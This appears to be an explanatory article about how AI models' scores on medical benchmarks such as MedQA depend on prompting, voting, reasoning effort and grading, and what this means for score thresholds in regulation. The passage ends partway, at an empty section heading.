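# Eliciting the best scores of AI models on medical benchmarks, and what score thresholds mean for regulation

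## What do medical benchmarks test, and what does it mean to elicit a model's best score?

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of medical questions with known answers. Researchers put the questions to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, and report the share it answers correctly. Many of the best-known benchmarks take their questions from doctors' exams, which provide thousands of multiple-choice questions that a computer can mark.

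A model's benchmark score depends on both what it has learned about medicine and how researchers test it. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do through prompts, worked examples, repeated runs, tools or extra computing time, without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Two teams can test the same model in good faith and get quite different scores. These differences were a technical nuisance when benchmarks mattered mainly to researchers, but they matter more now that developers cite the scores as evidence of medical ability and regulators are considering benchmark tests for medical AI.

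### Four sets of questions

MedQA imitates the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the three-step exam that doctors must pass to practise independently in the US. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020), Jin, Pan and colleagues gathered 12,723 English-language questions from real and mock exams that were free to read online, and randomly set aside 1,273 of them as the test set. One question describes a 27-year-old man who has had painful urination for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex with someone else on a recent trip. He has diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. His urine contains white blood cells, but a culture grows nothing. The model has to pick the most likely cause from chlamydia (the correct answer), tuberculosis, syphilis and lupus.

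To stay within fair-use law, the MedQA team randomly deleted one wrong option from each US question, leaving four. This made the test a little easier. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 got 81.4% right with four options and 78.6% with five.

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 questions in the style of two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. The questions cover 21 subjects and average about 13 words, much shorter than MedQA's case histories. Researchers usually report results on the development set of 4,183 questions rather than the separate test set of 6,150. This is slightly odd, since people normally use a development set to tune a method.

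PubMedQA tests reading more than recall. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) collected research papers whose titles are questions, such as whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces irregular heartbeat afterwards. The model receives the paper's abstract without its conclusion and must answer yes, no or maybe. The test set has 500 questions.

The fourth source is MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled it from online practice questions in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. Medical researchers use six of the subjects: clinical knowledge, medical genetics, anatomy, professional medicine, college biology and college medicine. These six contain 1,089 questions in total, according to *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a paper on medical question answering. Each subject has few questions, and in one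 with 100 questions, a single answer changes the score by one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Questions usually scored | Answer format | Score without medical knowledge | Human yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US) | 1,273 | four options | 25% | about 60% to pass the exam it imitates |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | four options | 25% | about 90% for strong candidates |
| PubMedQA | 500 | yes, no or maybe | 55.2%, by always answering "yes" | 78%, for one annotator |
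| MMLU, six medical parts | 1,089 | four options | 25% | about 87% on professional medicine, for candidates at the 95th percentile |

The meaning of a 75% score therefore depends on the benchmark. On PubMedQA, it is just below a single human reader's score and only 20 points above that of a program that always answers "yes". On MedMCQA, it is 50 points above random guessing but still well below the score of a good Indian medical graduate.

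### From question to score

Scoring starts with a prompt, the text the model receives. For their GPT-4 tests, Nori and colleagues used a short template. It began with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, followed by any solved examples, any background text (for PubMedQA, the abstract), the question and its lettered options, and finally the word "Answer" with an opening bracket. The model continues the text, and a program extracts the chosen letter and compares it with the answer key. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly.

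Extracting the model's answer was nearly trivial in the older method. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't need the model to write anything, because they took as its answer whichever of "A", "B", "C" and "D" it rated most probable as the next piece of text. Current models usually write out some reasoning before they answer, so the grading program has to find the answer in that text. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 61 models on 30 open benchmarks, found in trial runs that its grader was marking correct answers wrong because of their format. Smaller models and medically tuned ones caused most of the formatting problems, but even OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt called for a concise answer. The team then built a more flexible grader, which accepts the letter, the exact wording of the option, or both, ignores capitalization and punctuation,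 and tries to account for negation.

A model's score also depends on how vague answers are marked. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, had physicians grade ChatGPT's replies to sample questions from the licensing exam, and some replies were too vague to count as right or wrong. On the multiple-choice questions for Step 1, ChatGPT scored 55.8% with the vague replies excluded and 36.1% with them counted as wrong, a gap of almost 20 points due entirely to the marking rule. Human candidates face the stricter rule, because the real exam counts a missing answer as wrong, as Yaneva, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Examining ChatGPT Performance on USMLE Sample Items and Implications for Assessment*.

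### Ways of asking

The simplest prompt, called zero-shot, contains the question but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts a few solved questions first, so that the model can pick up the expected format and kind of answer without any change to its weights. Five randomly chosen examples raised GPT-4's score on the official USMLE self-assessment from 83.8% to 86.7%.

Chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Researchers can prompt for it with a phrase like "Let's think step by step" or by showing the model solved examples that include the reasoning. It had helped earlier models considerably on medical questions, but Nori and colleagues saw no gain when they tried a basic version on GPT-4 with the USMLE sample exam.

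Developers train reasoning models to reason at length before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) studied an early one, OpenAI's o1-preview. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Reasoning models now perform best, and they took the top places in Warner and colleagues' comparison.

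Fine-tuning is further training on selected material. It changes the model's weights, so it falls outside elicitation. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which was fine-tuned for medicine, is a well-known example. Developers also fine-tune general-purpose models to follow instructions and avoid harmful output, which can lower their benchmark scores. Nori and colleagues had access to a version of GPT-4 from before that stage. It scored 86.1% on MedQA, compared with 81.4% for the version OpenAI released.

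### Three scores for one model

A model's default score is its score under one plain, fixed prompt. Its best-elicited score is the highest anyone has obtained after a serious search for better prompting methods. GPT-4 scored 78.9% on MedQA when given only the question. Its close successor, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 90.2% with Medprompt, an elaborate prompting procedure that Microsoft researchers published in November 2023.

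A model's default score depends on what counts as a plain prompt, which has changed over time. In early 2023, a plain prompt asked for a single letter with no reasoning. Warner and colleagues started from each benchmark's original prompt where one existed, and otherwise from prompts in common use. Where those did not specify an answer format, they added an instruction to think step by step. Default scores from different years may therefore reflect different ways of prompting. The best-elicited score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because somebody may find a better prompt later. In March 2023, Nori and colleagues wrote that careful work on prompts and fine-tuning would very likely produce significantly higher scores. Eight months later, several of them reported achieving this with prompts alone in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori,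 Lee and colleagues, 2023).

The third score measures the deployed configuration, which is the whole product as people use it: the model, its operator's instructions, any documents it retrieves, its safeguards and its interface. This score can be higher or lower than the default score, because retrieved documents may supply a missing fact and a strict safeguard may block a correct answer. Most benchmark runs test the model outside the product. Warner and colleagues, for instance, reached the commercial models through programming interfaces rather than the apps that doctors and patients use. Kung and colleagues came closer to testing the product, since they entered their questions into ChatGPT itself, using a new chat for each.

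Which score someone needs depends on what they want to know. Anyone asking whether a model can do something at all needs its best score, and a developer announcing a model may want that score too. A researcher ranking many models needs to test each one with the same simple setup. Patients encounter only the deployed configuration, and usually have no four answer options to choose from, so they need a score measured under those conditions.

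### The licensing exam as a yardstick

Comparisons with the human pass mark took off in February 2023, with headlines reporting that AI had passed the US medical licensing exam (USMLE). Candidates typically have to answer about 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, though the exact figure varies by Step and exam form, according to USMLE's *Scores & Transcripts* page. Kung and colleagues reported that ChatGPT performed at or near this level on all three Steps, using sample questions from the exam's website with the image questions removed. In the same week, Gilson, Safranek and colleagues published *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?* (2023). In their tests, ChatGPT scored 64.4% for Step 1 and 57.8% for Step 2 on free official questions, but only 44% and 42% on questions from a commercial question bank.

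GPT-4 passed by a much wider margin a month later. Nori and colleagues tested it on two sets of official practice material, with only five solved examples in the prompt, and it scored 86.7% on both, more than 20 points above the pass mark. Their introduction describes these as zero-shot results, but their tables show zero-shot scores of 83.8% and 84.3%, which are also more than 20 points above the pass mark. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 53.6% and 58.8% on the same material.

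The exam's organisers responded to the early claims within days, saying that the evidence was insufficient because the studies had left out pictures, heart sounds and simulated cases, and because MedQA's questions came from an unaffiliated test-preparation company (USMLE, 2023). Yaneva and colleagues, researchers at the board that co-sponsors the exam, added that no AI system had taken the real exam, whose questions are secret. They gave ChatGPT the public sample questions three times and judged its results consistent with passing Steps 1 and 2, but insufficient to show whether it would pass Step 3, whose sample questions are easier than the real ones.

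Later models can score high enough to pass. By 2024, o1-preview scored above 91% on five of six official practice sets with a plain prompt. It is harder to say what a pass mark means for a model, because the mark is designed for people who have been through medical school. USMLE sets it using panels of physicians, surveys of medical educators and licensing officials, and data on how candidates perform, and adjusts it from time to time, as it did for Step 2 in July 2025. With these candidates, an examiner can assume that someone who answers the hard questions can also answer most of the easy ones and has learned to examine a patient.

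Neither assumption carries over safely to AI models. Yaneva and colleagues compared the questions ChatGPT got right with those that human candidates found easy. The correlation was 0.22 for Step 1, 0.23 for Step 2 and 0.03 for Step 3, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no match. So the difficulty of a question for humans hardly predicted whether ChatGPT would get it wrong. On self-assessment questions that refer to images, GPT-4 got about 70% right without seeing the images, partly by using ordinary test-taking strategy.

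*Beyond Benchmarks* (Sun, Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that a single accuracy figure neither explains what kinds of error a system makes nor predicts how it will do on a new task. Its example is the Japanese licensing exam, which GPT-4 passed although language models sometimes chose options that a doctor must never choose. (Japan fails any human candidate who picks four or more of these, whatever their total score.) The paper also notes that British medical students sit a practical assessment of clinical and professional skills alongside the knowledge test. Passing a written exam therefore meets only part of the requirements for registering as a doctor.

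A low score can also be hard to interpret. ChatGPT scored 36.1% on Step 1, for example, but much of the shortfall came from replies that did not commit to an answer. Both problems matter for regulation, which can use benchmark scores as two kinds of threshold. A minimum-score threshold is the score a system must reach before a regulator allows a given use, much like the passing score on the licensing exam for doctors. A trigger threshold is the score at which a model becomes subject to extra duties or scrutiny.

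## How does prompting raise a general model's score?

In autumn 2023, the highest published score on MedQA was 86.5%, from Google's medically tuned Med-PaLM 2. That November, Nori and colleagues reached 90.2% with a general-purpose model by using Medprompt, a prompting method that combines solved examples, chain of thought and repeated runs. Researchers already knew that all three techniques were useful, and Nori and colleagues built nothing specifically medical into the method.

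### Medprompt step by step

Medprompt prepares its examples before the model sees any test questions. It starts with questions whose answers are known, which for MedQA came from the benchmark's own training set. A small separate model turns each training question into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar questions get similar lists. GPT-4 then answers every training question, writing out its reasoning first. If its answer matches the answer key, the program stores the question with its embedding, the reasoning and the answer. Otherwise, the program discards the question, on the assumption that reasoning which led to a wrong answer would make a bad example.

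For each test question, the program computes an embedding and finds the five training questions whose embeddings are closest. It measures the distance between two embeddings v and w as 1 − (v·w)/(|v||w|), which is zero when they point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. The prompt presents the five questions with GPT-4's own reasoning and answers, followed by the test question. GPT-4 follows these examples by reasoning before it chooses an option. The program runs the prompt five times, shuffling the answer options each time, and reports the most common answer.

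The options are reordered because language models can favour an option for its position, regardless of its content. If the order stayed fixed, a preference for the first option would push all five runs towards the same answer. Shuffling the options before each run spreads those votes across different answers and also makes the five chains of reasoning more varied.

One question from the paper concerns a 22-year-old marathon runner with pain in his right ribs on long runs. His fourth and fifth ribs don't move properly as he breathes, and the model has to pick the muscle that would be most useful in correcting this. The options are (A) anterior scalene, (B) latissimus dorsi, (C) pectoralis minor and (D) quadratus lumborum. The answer is C, because only the pectoralis minor attaches to the third to fifth ribs. Suppose Medprompt met this as a test question and the five runs went as follows (the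 votes are invented):

| Run | Order of options A to D | Letter chosen | Muscle it stood for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | scalene, latissimus, pectoralis, quadratus | C | pectoralis minor |
| 2 | pectoralis, quadratus, scalene, latissimus | A | pectoralis minor |
| 3 | latissimus, pectoralis, quadratus, scalene | D | anterior scalene |
| 4 | quadratus, scalene, latissimus, pectoralis | D | pectoralis minor |
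| 5 | scalene, pectoralis, latissimus, quadratus | A | anterior scalene |

If the program counted letters, A and D would tie with two votes each, and both are wrong in the original order. So the program has to translate each letter back into the muscle it stood for in that run. Pectoralis minor then wins three votes to two, and the final answer is C.

The same question shows a weakness in the filter. The paper prints GPT-4's reasoning for it as an example of what the model can write. The reasoning reaches the right muscle but includes the false claim that the pectoralis minor can pull the ribs down when the shoulder blade is fixed, when the muscle actually lifts them. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a filter that checks only the final answer lets such mistakes through.

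### Where the points came from

GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA with five solved examples in the prompt, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2 and 90.2% for Medprompt. Near the top of the scale, error rates are more informative than scores. Med-PaLM 2 got 13.5% of the questions wrong and Medprompt got 9.8% wrong, so Medprompt made about 27% fewer errors, or about 47 fewer on the 1,273 test questions.

Medprompt also matched or beat Med-PaLM 2 on the eight other benchmarks in the comparison, though some of the margins were too small to mean much. On MedMCQA it led by 79.1% to 72.3%. The comparison favoured Google in one respect, because its researchers had picked the best of several prompting methods for each benchmark, while the Microsoft team used one method throughout.

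To find out what each part of Medprompt contributed, the team added the parts one at a time and measured the score after each. Microsoft's *The Power of Prompting*, a blog post about the work, gives the results:

| Prompt | MedQA score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 81.7% | |
| Add five random solved examples | 83.9% | +2.2 |
| Add GPT-4's own reasoning to the examples | 87.3% | +3.4 |
| Use the nearest examples instead of random ones | 88.4% | +1.1 |
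| Add a vote over five shuffled runs | 90.2% | +1.8 |

The paper reports a gain of 2.2 points from the vote, rather than 1.8. The 2.2 figure would match an expanded version of Medprompt that used 20 examples and 11 runs and scored 90.6%.

These gains depend on the order in which the team added the parts. The vote came last, when fewer errors were left to correct, and might have looked more useful if it had come first. Nori and colleagues point out that it would be sounder to calculate each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a part's contribution over every possible order. That would have taken many more runs, so they offer their figures as reasonable approximations.

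Chain of thought made the largest difference, and the score also varied with who wrote the reasoning. Nori and colleagues tested GPT-4 with five fixed examples and no voting. It scored 83.8% when the examples used reasoning that clinicians had written for Google's team, and 86.9% when they used reasoning GPT-4 had written itself. Nori and colleagues suggest that a model's own reasoning may suit its strengths better, or that the experts' reasoning may contain assumptions that don't hold for every question. But GPT-4's explanations were also longer and more detailed, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of authorship. A fairer test would have asked the clinicians to write at the same length.

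Medprompt also makes only five model calls per question, while Med-PaLM 2's most elaborate method, in which the model writes several answers and then uses them to produce a better one, took up to 44. Preparing Medprompt takes at least one further call per training question, but this is done only once. Increasing the examples from 5 to 20 and the runs from 5 to 11 more than doubled the number of calls and raised the score by 0.4 points.

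### Why voting helps less than it should

In theory, a majority vote over five runs could add far more than two points. If a model is right 80% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance that all five runs are right is 32.8%, that exactly four are right 41.0%, and that exactly three are right 20.5%. The majority would therefore be right 94.2% of the time, and voting would remove more than two-thirds of the errors.

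Medprompt's runs were far from independent. Voting raised the score from 88.4% for a single run to 90.2%, which removed about one in six errors. By the same calculation, voting over independent runs would have raised the score to 98.7% and removed almost nine in ten errors.

The five runs come from one model, so they share its gaps in knowledge. If a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and is right two times in three on the other 30, its average is still 80%. Voting can't change the result on the first 70 questions, but it raises accuracy on the other 30 from 67% to 79%, which brings the total to about 84%. Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 60%, a vote over five runs will be right only 32% of the time.

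Extra runs from the same model bring rapidly diminishing returns. In Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier*, increasing Medprompt from 5 runs to 20 raised its score across all 57 MMLU subjects from 89.1% to 89.56%. Shuffling the answer options between runs helps keep them from sharing errors caused by the model's preference for a position, but it can't supply a medical fact that the model never learned.

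### Was it only the prompt?

The paper presents its result as evidence that prompting alone can bring out specialist ability in a general-purpose model. There are two complications.

Medprompt relies on labelled questions from the benchmark's own training set, which have the same style and come from the same sources as the test questions. This is legitimate, and Med-PaLM 2 had the same advantage, since Google fine-tuned it on parts of these datasets. But a hospital that wanted to use Medprompt for its own task would first need a set of similar cases with reliable answers.

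A small set of examples might be enough. With five random examples and GPT-4's reasoning, the score was already 87.3%, above Med-PaLM 2's. Searching the whole training set for the nearest examples added only 1.1 points. Medprompt also beat a plain prompt on eight other sets of exam questions, in fields including law, accounting, electrical engineering and nursing. Its average gain there was 7.3 points, close to its 7.1-point gain on the medical benchmarks.

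The baseline and the result also came from different versions of GPT-4. The 81.4% dates from March 2023, when Nori and colleagues tested the model's first public release. In their 2024 follow-up, they state that the original Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a version from November 2023. (According to a footnote in the follow-up, the 81.4% comes from the initial release, although the table lists it under GPT-4 Turbo.) So the 8.8-point rise from 81.4% to 90.2% combines a better prompt with a newer model.

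The step-by-step results allow an estimate of each effect. They start at 81.7% for the question alone, compared with 78.9% for the first GPT-4. With five random examples, the score is 83.9%, compared with 81.4% for the first GPT-4. The 2023 paper describes these starting points as earlier work, but they don't match the earlier numbers. The most likely explanation is that the team ran them again on GPT-4 Turbo. If so, the newer model accounts for about 2.5 of the 8.8 points and better prompting for the other 6.3. Medprompt would still have cut GPT-4 Turbo's errors by 39% compared with an ordinary five-example prompt, though the original comparison implies 47%.

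### What changed with reasoning models

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024. Nori and colleagues gave it the MedQA questions with a plain prompt and no examples, and it scored 96.0%. It also beat GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt on MedMCQA (83.9% to 79.1%) and on five of the six medical parts of MMLU. On the sixth, clinical knowledge, GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt led by about two points.

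Since o1-preview might have seen old benchmark questions in training, the team also built a new test from the Japanese medical licensing exam of February 2024, which took place after the model's training data ended. They kept 275 five-option questions without images and left them in Japanese. With a plain prompt, o1-preview scored 98.2%, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. Human candidates usually need about 80% to pass. Since o1-preview can't have memorised these questions, most of its advantage over the GPT-4 models is probably real.

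The team then tried each part of Medprompt separately on o1-preview. Adding five solved examples to the prompt, which had helped GPT-4, significantly lowered o1-preview's MedQA score, and the effect across all the benchmarks ranged from neutral to harmful. Nori and colleagues suspect that the examples confused the model, and they note that OpenAI warns in its guide against putting too much retrieved material in the prompt. A more detailed task description helped slightly, and voting over shuffled runs still helped on every benchmark.

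The prompt could also affect scores by changing how long the model reasoned. In one version, the user claimed to be in an emergency and asked for an answer as fast as possible. In another, the user was in no hurry and told the model to study the problem for as long as it needed. The second prompt produced much longer reasoning and generally better scores. This is a new form of elicitation, in which the prompt affects how much the model reasons instead of showing it how to reason.

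Each step up in accuracy raised the cost about tenfold. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a cheaper model without built-in reasoning, answered all 1,273 MedQA questions for about $5 with solved examples in the prompt and got roughly 88% right. With Medprompt, it reached about 92% for $50. A vote over five runs of o1-preview scored about 96% for $500, or 39 cents per question. A single plain run of o1-preview also scored 96.0%, so the vote can't have added much on this benchmark. The model may already have been close to the highest achievable score, because some MedQA questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key.

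Medprompt on GPT-4 Turbo, which had held the record a year earlier, was less accurate than o1-preview and more expensive to run. For anyone who could afford o1-preview, its training had made most of the Medprompt procedure unnecessary.

### Medprompt on harder questions and smaller models

MedQA can no longer show whether prompting helps the best models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 95.6% on it in *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing* (2025) and 95.84% in *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026), about the same as o1-preview. On the wider range of biomedical tests in the first paper, the choice of prompt setting still changed GPT-5's average score by up to 3.1 points, with averages of 76.2%, 73.7% and 76.8% under the three settings tested.

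Published default scores for GPT-4o vary even more. Nori and colleagues measured 84.4% on MedQA with a plain prompt, while GPT-4o scored 88.8% and about 91.0% in the two GPT-5 studies. This gap of more than six points is about as large as Medprompt's whole gain over a five-example prompt on GPT-4 Turbo. Differences in prompts, answer extraction and possibly the exact release of GPT-4o could all contribute.

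To get away from the ceiling, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, collected 862 questions from eight medical datasets, choosing those that fewer than half of their ten test models could answer. They then compared nine ways of asking, including Medprompt and MDAgents, a system in which several copies of a model take on different roles and discuss the case. The average scores for four of these methods were:

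| Model | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with a vote | Medprompt | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% | 19.4% | 18.1% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 25.9% | 24.3% | 24.2% |
| o1-mini | 28.2% | 26.3% | 26.7% | 26.0% |
| o3-mini | 33.0% | 32.3% | 33.6% | 35.2% |

The benchmark consists of questions that most models get wrong. On these questions, Medprompt scored lower than ordinary chain of thought with three of the four models, and voting lowered the score slightly with all four. The drop from voting would be expected if errors are shared, because voting can't correct a model that tends to choose the wrong answer.

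Shao and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion about elaborate methods because they compare them with the plain prompt. With o3-mini, the strongest of the four models, the plain prompt scored 27.8%, chain of thought about 33% and MDAgents about 35%. They conclude that agent systems and built-in reasoning complement each other. But the comparison is shaky because the team used the models' plain answers to select the hard questions. The plain scores are therefore probably too low, and any second attempt would tend to score higher. More than half of o3-mini's gain from chain of thought also comes from one of the nine question sets, where its score rose from 15.0% to 40.3%. Since o3-mini already reasons by default, that rise may have more to do with how the program read its answers than with better medical reasoning.

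The comparison between chain of thought and MDAgents doesn't have these problems, since neither method was used to choose the questions. MDAgents scored about two points higher on o3-mini, or roughly 19 questions, and lower on the three weaker models. One narrow win out of four is weak evidence that only a strong model gains from a discussion with itself.

Small models don't seem to benefit much from Medprompt either. *small model syndrome* describes an attempt to rebuild Medprompt's components around Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The best score on MedQA, 64.03%, came from just asking the model to think step by step. Every version with solved examples did worse, including those with retrieved examples. Step-by-step prompting, or chain of thought, can also hurt. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026), it lowered the score of MedGemma, Google's medically tuned model.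 The original Medprompt result thus seems specific to a generation of models that were strong enough to learn from their own worked examples but not yet trained to reason without them.

### More thinking time

*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists Medprompt among the prompting techniques. It treats methods that use extra computing power while the model is answering as a separate family, which includes repeated sampling, refining a draft and letting the model reason at greater length. With many reasoning models, users can get longer reasoning without a clever prompt by changing the reasoning effort setting, which is typically low, medium or high.

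The clearest evidence that higher reasoning effort helps comes from Warner and colleagues, who varied this setting on OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Higher effort improved results on all but two of their medical benchmarks. One exception was PubMedQA, perhaps because its questions depend on reading a short abstract rather than on long chains of inference. However, the larger model's average win rate against other models rose only from 57.7% at medium effort to 58.7% at high effort.

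Warner and colleagues also found that models write more on the questions they get wrong. Hard questions probably lead to both long reasoning and wrong answers, which is a more likely explanation than too much thinking causing mistakes, since more effort raised scores overall. A model that writes more than another also doesn't necessarily do better. GPT-5.2 used fewer than 500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per answer on average, while the open model GLM 4.7 used more than five times as many and had a slightly lower win rate.

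In two other tests, extra effort barely raised accuracy. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested GPT-5 on fifty difficult radiology cases. The model diagnosed 25% correctly at low effort, 25% at medium and 26% at high, while the average time per case rose from 10 seconds to 66. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 148 tasks that involved auditing electronic health records. Accuracy was 71.6% at low effort and 72.3% at both higher settings, a difference of one task, although the model wrote 72% more at high effort than at low.

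*CliniCARE-Bench* offers a plausible reason why longer reasoning may not raise scores. The difficulty in its tasks lies in finding the right information in the record and telling similar verdicts apart, and thinking longer helps little with either. Something similar may apply to radiology, where a model that has misread an image can still be wrong however long it reasons. Thinking longer has the best chance of helping on licensing-exam questions, because the text already contains all the relevant facts.

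### Giving the model the missing fact

If a model lacks information it needs, the obvious remedy is to put it in the prompt. In MedCalc-Bench, models read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as APACHE II, which measures how severely ill an intensive-care patient is. The 61 models that Warner and colleagues tested averaged only 43.9% on it without a calculator.

*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) attributes most of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas. Scores rose by about 30 points when the prompt included the formula, several times the gain from Medprompt on MedQA. Arithmetic errors accounted for another 5 to 13 points, some of which a model could recover by running code. Only 3 to 5 points depended on picking the right values out of the patient's notes, the part of the task closest to a doctor's work. Few people would call a doctor incompetent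 for looking up the APACHE II formula, so the score with the formula provided seems more relevant for most purposes.

This is consistent with the o1-preview result, where extra text in the prompt lowered the score. A formula supplies something the model needs and may not reproduce correctly. The five solved exam questions given to o1-preview mainly demonstrate a way of reasoning, which a reasoning model has already learned.

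### A panel of doctors played by one model

The most ambitious attempt to get more out of existing models is Microsoft's MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator), a program that organises many calls to a model into a joint procedure. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive exercise and tested MAI-DxO on it. The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions and order tests. A second model, which has the full case file, reveals only the information the system requests. A third model grades the system's final diagnosis against the published one. The exercise also adds up what the visits and tests would have cost.

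In MAI-DxO, a single model plays the roles of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, the second chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth looks for cheaper alternatives to the tests, and the fifth checks the work for consistency. After discussing the case, they agree on whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis.

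This helped in the case of a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. With a plain prompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered from the first round that he might have swallowed something toxic in hospital. When it asked about hand sanitizer, he admitted drinking it, and a test confirmed the diagnosis, bringing the total cost to $795.

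| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with a plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel raised accuracy by 11 points on average across models from several companies, and the weaker models gained most. For o3 and the smaller o4-mini, a single panel's improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, although the savings were clear. o3's accuracy rose significantly only when several panels worked in parallel and a further panel chose among their diagnoses. Each parallel panel orders its own tests, so the final choice draws on more information about the patient as well as more opinions, unlike a vote among five answers to the same exam question.

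The gains don't seem to come from fitting the procedure to particular cases. The team developed it mainly on a different model, GPT-4.1, and kept the 56 newest cases hidden until the design was final. MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the rest. Memorised answers can't explain much of the result either, because most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

The savings need a more cautious reading because some of the $3,115 difference between o3 alone and o3 with a single unbudgeted panel may come from an instruction that would fit in one sentence. The plain prompt told o3 to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis but didn't mention money, while MAI-DxO has a role devoted to saving it. Nori and colleagues don't report what o3 would have spent if the plain prompt had also asked it to keep costs down.

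## Do medically tuned models beat general ones when both are well prompted?

When researchers compare medically tuned models with general-purpose ones, they often give one model a carefully chosen prompt and the other a plain one. The developers of a medical model know which prompt suits it, but they may give the general model the same prompt or copy its score from another paper. If the medical model scores higher, the reason could be its extra training or just the prompt.

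GPT-4 with Medprompt outscored Med-PaLM 2, but that doesn't settle the question either, because the two models came from different companies and differed in much more than medical training. Measuring the effect of tuning requires comparing two models that differ only in the tuning, each with a prompt that suits it.

### Pairing each medical model with its base

Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* for seven medical models that anyone can download. Developers had built each one by training a general model, such as Meta's Llama 2, further on medical text, mostly research articles from the PubMed database. Jeong and colleagues tested each medical model against its base model, the general model it came from, on 13 sets of exam-style questions: MedQA with four options and with five, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and nine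 subjects from MMLU.

For every model and question set, the team searched for a good prompt. They combined 11 formats with 10 sets of three solved examples, giving 110 prompts. The formats had the same meaning but differed in details such as punctuation, capital letters and labels. The team scored each prompt on up to 500 practice questions and used the best one for the real test. If a model's developer had recommended a format, the team kept it and searched only over the examples.

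They also checked whether each lead could be due to luck. They redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and calculated the gap between the two models each time. They counted a win for the medical model if the middle 95% of these gaps were all above zero, a loss if they were all below zero, and a tie otherwise.

With three examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Only BioMistral-7B had more wins than losses both with and without examples, and its scores were fairly low.

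Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison with two common shortcuts. They chose the prompt to suit the medical model and used the same prompt for its base model, and they counted any lead, however small, as a win. In tests with no examples in the prompt, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.4% to 70.5%.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), the extended version of the study, shows how small the differences between prompts can be. When each model had its own prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B beat its base, Llama-2-70B, on none of 11 question sets and lost on four. When both models used the prompt that suited Clinical-Camel, it won on six and lost on none. For one of these sets, the two preferred prompts differed mainly in their labels, apart from their examples. Clinical-Camel did best with asterisks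 around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, while Llama did best with hash marks before the word and a colon after it.

A tie means only that the test couldn't detect a difference between the two models, and the nine MMLU subjects have just 100 to 310 questions each. Suppose that on 20 out of 100 questions, only one of the two models is right. The medical model would need a lead of about nine points to count as the winner, so a real gain of a few points would usually look like a tie.

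The losses, on the other hand, probably exaggerate the harm done by medical training, because many of them seem to come from badly formatted answers rather than lost medical knowledge. The team marked an answer wrong if its wording didn't match an option or matched more than one. When they instead took the letter the model rated most probable, the share of losses fell from 38% to 15%, while the share of wins stayed at about 11%.

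### Clinical notes and further training

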